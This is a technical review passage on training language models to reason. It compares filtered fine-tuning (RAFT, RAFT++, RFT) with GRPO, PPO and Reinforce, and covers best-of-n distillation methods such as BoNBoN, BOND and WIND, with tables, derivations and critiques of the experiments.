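| Method | Do wrong answers enter the loss? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | Not reported |
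| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes, if the prompt also has a correct answer | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Plain RAFT matched PPO on the Qwen model but trailed GRPO by 4 points. RAFT++ reduced the gap with GRPO to 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. These results have no error bars. Averaging over 16 answers per problem evens out the randomness of sampling, but it doesn't show how much a second training run would differ, and that difference can be large. In Chaudhry's experiment, three GRPO runs that differed only in random seed scored 70.0%, 75.3% and 77.7% on one set of prompts, though they stayed within a point of each other on another.

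*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) provides a second comparison, by a team with several of the same members. Averaged over five test sets, RAFT++ scored 49.06% and GRPO 49.07% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version, GRPO led by 38.1% to 36.4%. Parity therefore looks credible for the 7-billion-parameter model, but GRPO may have a slight lead on the smaller models.

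Xiong and colleagues do not make clear how thoroughly they tuned each method. In describing the set-up, they say they took most settings for Reinforce, GRPO and PPO from the recommendations of verl, the software they used, and gave RAFT and RAFT++ the GRPO settings. In the caption to their results, they say they tuned the batch size, mini-batch size and learning rate of every algorithm to get its best performance. Both could be true if the search ended at the recommended values, but they do not give the number of settings tried in either place. If RAFT did run on settings chosen for GRPO, its score may understate what it can do. PPO's score is even more doubtful because on Qwen it was lower than that of plain Reinforce, a much simpler algorithm. RAFT's tie with PPO is therefore weaker evidence than RAFT++'s tie with GRPO.

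### What RAFT++ changes

RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT, to correct for answers that are out of date after the first update. For each kept answer $y$, with $|y|$ tokens, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the ratio for the token at position $t$. Every kept answer counts positively, so the lower limit never takes effect and each term is simply the smaller of $\rho_t$ and $1+\epsilon$. Below the upper limit, the gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by $\rho_t$. Above it the gradient is zero.

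The ratio helps only when it is clipped. When Xiong and colleagues added it to RAFT without clipping, the Qwen model received less reward in training than with plain RAFT. They suspect that a few tokens with very large ratios caused oversized updates.

RAFT++ led GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, so it would have been the better choice for a developer who could train for only that long. Xiong and colleagues link its later slowdown to falling entropy and conclude that wrong answers help a policy keep exploring. Some of the lost exploration may also come from clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can grow in one batch. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times, still without using wrong answers, helped to stabilise the Llama model's entropy and improved RAFT++ late in training. The limit restrains rare tokens most, because at 1.2 a token with a probability of 1%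 can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% reaches certainty before it meets the limit.

### Which part of GRPO made the difference

To find out why GRPO beat Reinforce, Xiong and colleagues trained the Llama model with several versions between the two. Their Reinforce weights each correct answer +1 and each wrong answer -1, with no baseline. Removing prompts on which all four answers were wrong raised the training reward more than any other single change, while removing only those on which all four were right did little. Reinforce-Rej, which removes both kinds, had a slightly higher reward and steadier entropy. Also dividing the rewards by their standard deviation added almost nothing.

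Prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong can harm training because they contain no information about what a better answer would look like. If every answer has the same reward, the policy gradient for that prompt is zero on average, so the four negative updates add only noise. In later steps on the same batch, they also make those four answers less likely without favouring a correct one. GRPO and RAFT ignore such prompts automatically, which would explain how RAFT beat Reinforce on Llama while using less information.

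Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO improves on Reinforce mainly because of this implicit filtering, but one of their variants is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Subtracting each prompt's average reward also gives all-wrong prompts a weight of zero, yet this variant didn't raise the reward, and the policy drifted further from its starting point. As they describe it, the variant differs from GRPO only in not dividing by the standard deviation, and adding that division to Reinforce-Rej made little difference. The ablation also used only one model and measured reward in training instead of accuracy on new problems. It is good evidence that all-wrong prompts hurt Reinforce, but weaker evidence that dropping them explains GRPO's success.

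### A comparison that gave filtering the better tuning

Chaudhry tuned the filtering method but not GRPO, so that a poorly tuned baseline couldn't explain a win for GRPO. The task consists of generated arithmetic puzzles, each with a single integer as the answer. In one, the solver takes the whole numbers from 3 to 51 that are even and divisible by 8, squares them, reverses the digits of each square, and finds the median of the results (652). Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA and ran each configuration with three random seeds.

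For RFT, the starting model wrote 192 answers to each prompt in a single round of sampling, and training used every distinct correct one. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of epochs on each of three prompt sets, 27 runs in all, and kept the best on validation problems. GRPO used one recipe from earlier work on the same task, with small changes. It ran for 300 steps and sampled eight new answers to each of eight prompts per step. This came to 19,200 answers, the same number RFT sampled on the easy and mixed prompt sets.

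The starting model scored 67.3% on 300 held-out problems when it always chose the most likely token. The trained models scored as follows under the same conditions.

| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 (4.8 to 12.1) |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 (4.8 to 13.7) |
| 73 curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 (6.7 to 15.1) |

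The curated set tests whether GRPO's advantage comes from its choice of prompts. It contains only the mixed prompts that the starting model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts, since these are likely to give GRPO something to learn from. Chaudhry predicted before training that RFT would recover most of its deficit on this set, but it scored 2.7 points lower than when trained on the full mixed set. A likely reason is that curation removed 20 hard problems that the starting model never solved in eight attempts. RFT could have learned from about 15 of them, because its 192 attempts found a correct answer to all but five of the 100 mixed prompts.

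Most of GRPO's improvement on the mixed and curated sets came from hard problems. The starting model solved 29% of the hard test problems, the RFT models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. The starting model could already solve these problems sometimes. On a subset of 100 test problems, it solved 98% at least once in 64 attempts, slightly more than the GRPO models did. GRPO made the model more reliable at problems it had previously solved only occasionally, which fine-tuning on those occasional successes would ideally do too.

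Chaudhry also ran three rounds of RFT on the curated prompts, sampling new answers from the latest policy in each round. This recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. The gain is suggestive at best, since moving a model to a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points. The iterated version also took more training steps than the single round, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the fresher answers.

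The experiment covers one synthetic task, one 4-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA, at most 100 prompts and three seeds. The comparison on curated prompts was planned in advance, but it gave GRPO 19,200 answers and RFT 14,016. Chaudhry added the comparisons with equal numbers of answers after seeing the test results. Answers longer than 4,352 tokens counted as wrong, and the GRPO models wrote longer answers. The limit can't account for GRPO's lead on the main test, because GRPO would still be 6.0 to 7.8 points ahead if every truncated RFT answer were right and every truncated GRPO answer wrong. On harder problems from outside the training range, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those results.

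A more serious limitation is that single-round RFT barely improved on the starting model. At a sampling temperature of 1.0, its accuracy rose from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, but a control run that rewarded only a complete answer in the right format reached 60%. Xiong and colleagues' RAFT, in contrast, doubled the starting models' scores, though also at a temperature of 1.0, where learning to format answers can produce some of the gain. Chaudhry therefore claims only that GRPO beat this RFT recipe.

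### How much each prompt counts

Chaudhry suggests that keeping every correct answer might have weakened RFT, because the problems that the starting model found easy supplied most of the data. Hard problems were 34 of the 100 mixed prompts but contributed only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers, or 7%.

Suppose the policy solves one prompt 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and it writes ten answers to each. Keeping every correct answer typically gives nine examples for the easy prompt and one for the hard prompt, so the easy prompt supplies 90% of the training data.

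GRPO weights the same answers differently. With a pass rate of $p$ and rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A correct answer therefore has the advantage

$$\hat{A}^{+} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

This is 1/3 for the easy prompt and 3 for the hard one. Nine answers with a weight of 1/3 add up to 3, and so does one answer with a weight of 3. Per sampled answer, the total positive weight of a prompt is

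$$p\,\hat{A}^{+} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which is 0.3 for both prompts. It peaks at 0.5 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and falls to zero for one that it always or never solves. The wrong answers have the same total weight with a negative sign.

The nine-to-one ratio overstates the difference for the first update on fresh answers. In that update, training on all the correct answers follows the gradient of the pass rate on average, and GRPO follows the same gradient divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This divisor is 0.3 for both prompts, so the two methods give them the same relative weight. But filtering is noisier. If the gradients of individual answers are about equally large, the easy prompt contributes variance proportional to $p = 0.9$ with filtering and to $p(1-p) = 0.09$ once the average reward is subtracted, as in GRPO. For the hard prompt, the figures are 0.1 and 0.09. Most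 of the filtered data therefore comes from the easy prompt, where the model has little left to learn.

The average balance no longer holds after the first update, and further passes over the data keep raising the probability of the nine easy answers. The imbalance should be most harmful when a developer makes many passes over a fixed dataset. Chaudhry's selected RFT settings used four or eight passes.

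The easiest remedy is to cap the number of correct answers per prompt, as ReST-EM does. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of training models to judge code, tested a cap in RAFT with fresh samples. Keeping all correct answers scored 51.2 and keeping at most five per prompt scored 67.2, each with a margin of about 0.5. RAFT++ scored 60.4. *Aletheia* attributes the low score without a cap to overfitting on easy examples. The 16-point effect is larger than the gap between GRPO and RFT in Chaudhry's experiment, but it comes from a different task, so it doesn't show that a cap would have closed that gap.

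A cap seems useful only where the loss doesn't already balance the prompts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tried something similar in a method descended from GRPO, discarding surplus correct answers on prompts that the model solved at least half the time. Average accuracy fell from 34.5% to 33.2%.

Yao and colleagues instead varied the number of answers sampled per prompt. Their method estimates each prompt's pass rate, then samples more answers to difficult prompts and fewer to those that the model seems unlikely to solve, while also accounting for gradient size. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised RAFT++ from 36.4% to 39.6% and GRPO from 38.1% to 40.4%. RAFT++ with this sampling scored higher than ordinary GRPO, but GRPO kept a small lead when both used it. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the change added less than a point to either method.

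### Is GRPO itself a form of filtered fine-tuning?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO and filtered fine-tuning differ mostly in vocabulary. They drop the KL penalty from the GRPO objective and assume that no token reaches the clipping limits. Because GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, the objective then reduces to a sum in which correct answers have one positive weight and wrong answers have one negative weight. Setting the two weights to the same size gives what they call filtered iterative SFT.

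That method raises the probability of correct answers and lowers the probability of wrong ones. Ordinary SFT does only the first, so the method is closer to Reinforce than to RAFT. It matched GRPO, which suggests that the exact weights matter little. To test whether wrong answers are needed, Samineni and colleagues also trained a version that uses only correct ones. All versions drew fresh answers from the current policy. The tasks were GSM8K and Countdown, in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target.

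| Model and task | GRPO | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 57.3 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 84.6 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 44.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 53.6 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 56.0 | 56.9 | 54.9 |

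On GSM8K, training on correct answers alone trailed GRPO by 2.6 to 4.7 points on all four models, and adding the wrong answers raised scores by 1.4 to 5.8 points. Because these results were consistent, wrong answers likely provide a real but modest benefit. Results on Countdown were inconsistent, with training on correct answers alone leading by 6 points on one model and trailing by 18 on another.

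Samineni and colleagues also compared the version that includes wrong answers with GRPO and PPO on two larger models, and the GSM8K scores were within two points of each other. One of these models, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, scored 0.07% before this training. A model tuned for mathematics is unlikely to be that bad at school word problems, so its answers were probably in a format the verifier didn't accept. If so, the similar final scores may show only that all three methods taught it the format.

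*Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence for training on wrong answers. The paper compares GRPO with RAFT and with a positive-only version of GRPO that ignores answers with below-average reward, using LoRA to train three small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems. With both alternatives, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct collapsed into very short answers within 20 steps. Its average score on five English mathematics tests was 19.8% before training, 25.6% after GRPO, 17.0% after positive-only GRPO and 8.7% after RAFT. The two larger models did not collapse at once. GRPO led RAFT by 37.3% to 36.0% on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and by 20.1% to 19.0% on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

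Their version of RAFT differs from that of Xiong and colleagues in a way that could have contributed to the collapse. It keeps the top-ranked answer to each prompt, and the reward included 0.1 points for correct formatting. When all eight answers are wrong, as will often happen with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, RAFT may train on a well-formatted wrong answer as fully as on a correct one. But this can't be the entire explanation, because the positive-only GRPO ignores groups with equal rewards and collapsed too.

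Carrino and colleagues also removed PPO's ratio and clipping from GRPO while keeping the group-relative advantages, and the result did slightly better than GRPO on the English tests. This is compatible with the benefit of clipping in RAFT++. Xiong and colleagues removed the clipping but kept the ratio, which leaves large ratios uncontrolled, while Carrino and colleagues removed both and defined their update on samples from the current policy, for which the ratio is always 1.

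### What could reconcile the results

The studies differ most clearly in how often they sampled new answers. RAFT++ drew new answers in every iteration and finished between 0 and 2 points behind GRPO in all four comparisons by Xiong and colleagues and Yao and colleagues. Chaudhry's RFT drew all its answers before training, making it an offline method, and finished 8 to 11 points behind. Sampling in three rounds recovered part of that deficit, but GRPO refreshed its answers 300 times. Frequent sampling isn't always enough, given the collapse of the 0.5-billion-parameter model and the 18-point deficit on Countdown.

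The number of problems may matter as much as how often the model samples new answers. At 1,024 prompts per iteration, Xiong and colleagues could train for about 840 iterations before repeating a problem. Chaudhry's mixed set had only 100 problems, and RFT made four passes over an average of 80 correct answers to each. A model can memorise those answers without learning a method that works on new problems. GRPO also returned to each prompt, 24 times on average, but it trained on newly sampled answers each time. This experiment combined few prompts with infrequent sampling, so it can't separate their effects.

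Prompt weighting alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because RAFT++ also keeps every correct answer and nearly matched GRPO. Weighting could still have contributed in combination with repeated passes over a fixed set. The learning rate is a less likely cause, because Chaudhry's sweep included the rate GRPO used, and that rate was selected for RFT on the easy and mixed prompts.

Training on wrong answers probably accounts for some of the rest of the gap. It added a few points in the GSM8K results of Samineni and colleagues when sampling was equally frequent, but Chaudhry's experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of 300 refreshes. Separating the two would take an RFT run on the same prompts, with fresh answers at every step and a limit on correct answers per prompt, and then the same run with wrong answers included. Chaudhry lacked the compute to test per-step sampling or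 a limit. None of the models in these comparisons with GRPO had more than 8 billion parameters.

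## Best-of-n distillation

Best-of-n requires no training. The model generates $n$ answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. It has often matched online reinforcement learning, but each returned answer takes about $n$ times as much compute to generate. Distillation aims to avoid this extra compute at inference by training a model to produce single answers as good as those best-of-n selects. RAFT does this by fine-tuning on the top-scoring answer to each prompt.

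### The best-of-n distribution

Suppose that no two answers have the same reward and that the reference model almost never writes the same answer twice. Let $Q(y)$ be the share of the reference model's answers to the prompt that score no higher than $y$, so that an answer at the 90th percentile has $Q = 0.9$. An answer wins if it appears in one of the $n$ draws and the other $n-1$ all score lower, which gives

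$$\pi_{\mathrm{bon}}(y \mid x) = n\,Q(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Best-of-4 multiplies the odds of a 90th-percentile answer relative to a median one by $(0.9/0.5)^3$, or about 5.8. Best-of-16 multiplies them by about 6,700. Best-of-n depends only on how the rewards rank the answers, so doubling every reward has no effect on it, but would change the optimum of the RLHF objective.

For single answers from the reference model, $Q$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the winners its density at $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log Q$ is $-1/n$. The KL divergence from the reference model follows directly:

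$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{bon}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log Q] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Best-of-n beats a single answer from the reference model with probability $n/(n+1)$. The single answer and the $n$ candidates are $n+1$ independent samples from the same model, so each is equally likely to be the best, and the single answer wins with probability $1/(n+1)$.

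| $n$ | KL divergence | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |

The KL divergence grows so slowly with n that reaching 10 would take about 60,000 answers per prompt. The formula is only an upper bound when answers repeat or rewards tie. For example, suppose a model solves a problem half the time and a verifier marks each answer right or wrong. Best-of-16, choosing at random among the correct answers, is almost always right, but its KL divergence is only about $\log 2$, or 0.69, because the correct answers keep their relative probabilities.

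*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the highest win rate possible at each level of KL divergence. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(cQ)$, where the constant $c$ sets the KL divergence. Best-of-n's win rate is less than one percentage point below this maximum, and the gap is largest at $n = 2$. But the win rate is measured with the same reward used to select the best-of-n answers, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer those answers. A win rate also ignores the size of each win, which Gui and colleagues acknowledge makes it a poor fit for rewards with an absolute scale.

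*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best-of-n distribution above is the exact solution to the RLHF objective with $\log Q$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. With this reward, moving from the 10th to the 20th percentile is worth as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th, so best-of-n is better described as avoiding bad answers than as seeking excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes flaws in the reward model harder to exploit.

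With the original reward, best-of-n and the RLHF optimum are different distributions, but they can be close. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves under simplifying assumptions that they converge as answers get longer if $n$ grows exponentially with length. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n as the RLHF optimum with a $\beta$ that falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{2\log n}$, but this approximation depends on strong assumptions.

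### Exact rejection sampling and RSO

A different selection rule produces samples from the RLHF optimum itself. Draw an answer from the reference model and accept it with probability

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The accepted answers then occur in proportion to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, because $r_{\max}$ is the same for every answer and cancels. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, describe this as a folklore result.

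The drawback is that this method can waste many samples, especially when $\beta$ is small. An answer one point below the maximum reward has a 14% chance of acceptance at $\beta = 0.5$, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance at $\beta = 0.1$. Best-of-n avoids this problem by always keeping one answer in $n$, but it samples from a somewhat different distribution. Anil and colleagues prove that any rule whose acceptance probability rises with the reward also solves a KL-regularised reward problem, but with a reshaped reward.

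*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced RSO, a method that uses rejection sampling to build preference pairs. Liu, Zhao and colleagues argue that because DPO is meant to estimate the optimal policy, it should learn from pairs sampled from that policy. They first train a ranking model on human preferences. They then generate 64 answers per prompt with the SFT model and select 8 by rejection sampling, using the highest reward among the remaining answers to estimate the maximum reward, $r_{\max}$. The ranking model labels pairs of the selected answers, and they train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss or a similar one.

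The parameter $\beta$ controls how much to trust the ranking model. A value of zero selects the top 8 answers, while a very large value selects 8 at random. The best setting among 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 was 0.5.

The model trained in the main experiments was a T5 with 770 million parameters. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which Google's PaLM 2-L judged each method's answer better than the dataset's target answer.

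| Training data and loss | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Best sampled answer, SFT | 53.8 | 25.0 |
| Existing human-labelled pairs, DPO | 67.7 | 24.0 |
| Pairs sampled from the SFT model, DPO | 69.0 | 39.6 |
| Pairs chosen by RSO, DPO | 71.9 | 41.0 |

On dialogues, nearly all of the gain over ordinary DPO came from switching to answers that the SFT model wrote itself, and rejection sampling added only 1.4 points. On summaries, rejection sampling added 2.8 points, but a tournament among all 64 answers achieved most of that gain without it, reaching 71.1%. Human raters were more favourable to RSO. Choosing among three summaries, they preferred RSO's 48% of the time, ordinary DPO's 21% and the one from DPO on SFT samples 10%.

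RSO is offline because the SFT model generates all the answers before training starts. Liu and colleagues compared it only with other offline methods, so their experiments show how to improve offline training but not whether RSO matches PPO.

### Why best-of-n can match RL without showing that distillation does

Interest in distillation grew out of good results for best-of-n itself. Sessa and colleagues cite two papers as evidence that best-of-n achieves high rewards at low KL divergence: OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). They also cite *Scaling Laws* for a limit on the method, since a large enough $n$ selects answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

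*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) compared best-of-n with PPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia-2.8B, an open model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. A larger reward model, which none of the methods had trained on, scored the results. Best-of-100 earned a higher average reward and win rate than PPO at all four sampling temperatures tested.

This comparison doesn't count the compute needed to use the model. If each of PPO's 10,000 training episodes produced one summary, best-of-100 would generate as many summaries for its first 100 requests as PPO did in all of its training. Best-of-n also has to run a reward model for every request. However, *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that updating the reward model takes effect without retraining the language model, which helps developers whose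 preferences change often.

A strong best-of-n result therefore shows that a better distribution exists close to the reference model. Whether a network can learn that distribution from a fixed set of samples has so far depended on the loss.

### Distilling from fixed samples

The obvious method is one round of RFT on the best of $n$ answers from the reference model. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this recovers the best-of-n distribution exactly. In practice, Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement over the reference model, and Amini and colleagues found that SFT on the winning answers gave a poor tradeoff between reward and drift from that model.

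A likely reason is that one winning answer contains little information about what made it win. At $n = 8$, the KL divergence between winners and ordinary answers is 1.2 per answer, or about 0.012 per token for a 100-token answer, so SFT trains mostly on text the model would have written anyway. Comparing a winner with a loser makes the difference easier to find.

BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, therefore trains on the best and the worst of $n$ answers. The best-of-n formula fixes how much the log-probability ratio should differ between them. The average of $\log Q$ is $-1/n$ for the best answer and $-(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n})$ for the worst. Multiplying the gap by $n-1$ gives the target

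$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{bon}}(y_{\mathrm{best}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\mathrm{best}})} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{bon}}(y_{\mathrm{worst}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\mathrm{worst}})}\right] = (n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

For $n = 8$ this is about 18.2. IPO trains towards a fixed margin, so BoNBoN uses the IPO loss with this number as the margin and has no $\beta$ to tune. Like other contrastive losses, IPO can lower the probability of both answers, and Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. Adding a small amount of SFT on the best answer prevents this.

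BoNBoN was tested with Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries. An existing reward model served as the true reward, both for choosing the training answers and for judging the results. At a given amount of drift, BoNBoN had a higher win rate than DPO or IPO, including versions trained on the same best and worst answers. DPO and IPO could reach similar win rates only at settings that caused much more drift, in some cases nearly doubling the length of the answers.

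Gui and colleagues suggest that the gap between online and offline training "may be artificial", because an offline procedure can learn a policy that is nearly optimal for win rate, but they leave the comparison with an online baseline to future work. Amini and colleagues later made that comparison in a summarisation experiment. BoNBoN and DPO were competitive with the online methods at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 but dropped sharply at 0.75 and 1, where their average rewards were close to or below the SFT model's.

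Sampling at temperature 1 draws from the distribution the policy learned, while a low temperature suppresses unlikely words. The drop suggests that the offline policies gave good answers high probability but also left too much on poor ones. A fixed dataset contains few of these poor answers, so training on it can't directly identify them and lower their probability. Online training can do this because the policy generates the poor answers and the reward model gives them low scores.

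Amini and colleagues also found that DPO did better than PPO on one metric and worse on another. They trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and varied the strength of regularisation for each method. DPO learned from six reviews per prompt, sampled before training. DPO produced 42% of the trained models that no other beat on both win rate and KL divergence, and PPO produced 4%. With average reward in place of win rate, DPO produced 10% and PPO 33%. These shares don't measure how far apart the methods were, and PPO ran with its library's default settings, so they are weak evidence that DPO is better even on win rate.

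### Distilling with fresh samples

Amini and colleagues' own method, variational best-of-n, makes the policy's distribution match best-of-n's by training on answers from the current policy. It minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{bon}})$, which is equivalent to maximising

$$(n-1)\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log Q(y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

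This is the RLHF objective with $\log Q$ as the reward, and Amini and colleagues optimise it with PPO. They estimate $Q$ by comparing each answer's reward with those of about 200 answers that the reference model generated before training. Because $n$ is a number in the objective, raising it to 100 doesn't require more samples.

The comparison with ordinary PPO therefore tests two rewards under the same online algorithm. In the film-review experiment, half of the unbeaten models on both metrics came from variational best-of-n. On Reddit summaries, with $n = 100$ and three random seeds for sampling at each temperature, it significantly outperformed ordinary PPO at the two lower temperatures and performed about as well at the two higher ones. PPO used only $\beta = 0.05$ there, which Amini and colleagues treat as equivalent to $n = 100$. A different value might have narrowed the gap.

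BOND, from Google DeepMind, combines SFT on winners with variational best-of-n. SFT on winners minimises the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{bon}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is large when the policy misses answers that best-of-n would give. Variational best-of-n minimises the reverse divergence, which is large when the policy gives answers that best-of-n would avoid. BOND minimises a weighted average of the two, called the Jeffreys divergence.

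Sessa and colleagues tested the two terms separately on XSum, a news summarisation dataset, using T5 models and 16 samples per prompt to estimate $Q$. With $n = 8$, training on the forward term alone raised the policy's reward quantile much less than training on the backward term or on an equal mix. The forward term uses only samples from the frozen reference model, so training on it alone amounts to offline filtering. The result suggests that training on the policy's own answers works better, although the two terms also use different losses.

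The forward term needs $n$ samples for each training example, so a large $n$ takes a lot of compute. BOND avoids this by repeating distillation with a small $n$. Applying best-of-2 to a model that already reproduces best-of-2 gives best-of-4, and ten perfect rounds would give best-of-1,024. The same arithmetic helps explain how RAFT can change a model substantially even if one round of SFT on winners does little. Ten perfect rounds with eight answers each would amount to best-of-$8^{10}$, or more than a billion.

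The practical version, J-BOND, works as follows:

1. An "anchor" model starts as a copy of the reference model and slowly follows the policy. After every update, its weights become a weighted average of their old values and the policy's.
2. For each prompt, the anchor writes two answers and the policy writes one.
3. The forward term applies SFT to the better of the anchor's two answers.
4. The backward term gives the policy's answer a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor answers and zero otherwise. A median answer loses to both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-\tfrac{1}{4}\log 16 = \log 0.5$, the correct value of $\log Q$.
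5. An optional extra penalty keeps the policy near the anchor.

Sessa and colleagues used REINFORCE on Gemma 7B as the online baseline, with four KL penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND achieved more reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did at any of the four settings. They report this result as curves, without a numerical margin. J-BOND generated three answers per prompt and REINFORCE generated two, so J-BOND used more samples over the same number of steps. The curves plot reward-model scores, so they don't show how much of the difference people would notice.

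*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows that repeated best-of-n converges to an equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the higher reward. Without a pull back towards the reference model, the equilibrium does not account for drift from it at all. WIND solves a closely related game whose solution, when there is no KL penalty, is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In each round, the latest policy generates two new answers per prompt, a preference model compares them, and the policy trains towards a target that combines the result with its previous probabilities and those of the reference model.

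Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. They compared WIND with SPPO, another self-play method, and with their own variant of J-BOND. On GSM8K, WIND's final model scored 77.2%, compared with 74.9% for SPPO and 76.1% for J-BOND. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates conversations out of 10, WIND scored 8.20, SPPO 7.91 and J-BOND 7.78. SPPO's MT-Bench score had fallen from 8.03 after the first round, so part of WIND's final lead comes from SPPO getting worse. SPPO beat WIND on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, by 80.9% to 79.3%. All three methods draw fresh samples, and the experiment had no PPO or GRPO baseline.

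| Method | Who writes the training answers | Offline or online | Comparison with online RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of SFT on winners | The reference model | Offline | Poor trade between reward and drift in Amini and colleagues' tests |
| RSO | The SFT model | Offline | None |
| BoNBoN | The reference model | Offline | Competitive with PPO only at low temperatures |
| Variational best-of-n | The current policy | Online | Ahead of PPO at low temperatures, about equal at high ones |
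| J-BOND | The current policy and a moving anchor | Online | More reward than REINFORCE at equal KL divergence |
| WIND | The latest policy, each round | Online | Compared only with SPPO and a J-BOND variant |

The distillation methods with the best results against online RL are thus also online. Their results are evidence for replacing the raw reward with a rank, and perhaps for adding SFT on winners, but not for stopping sampling during training.

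### Released models and later work

Sessa and colleagues say that Google used J-BOND to fine-tune Gemma 1.1 2B and 7B, RecurrentGemma 2B and 9B, and CodeGemma 1.1, so best-of-n distillation was practical enough for released models. They also say that Gemma 1.1 7B outperformed Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct on safety and instruction following, but those two models differ in far more than their last stage of training.

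Offline filtering had a clearer win in image generation. Anil and colleagues developed P-GRAFT for diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps. P-GRAFT generates images with the original model, selects those with high rewards, and fine-tunes the model only on the early steps that led to them. The original model completes the remaining steps. The method is offline because all the training images come from the original model. On Stable Diffusion v2, it scored higher than policy-gradient methods on VQAScore, an automatic measure of how well an image matches its prompt, and improved on the original model by 8.81% in relative terms.

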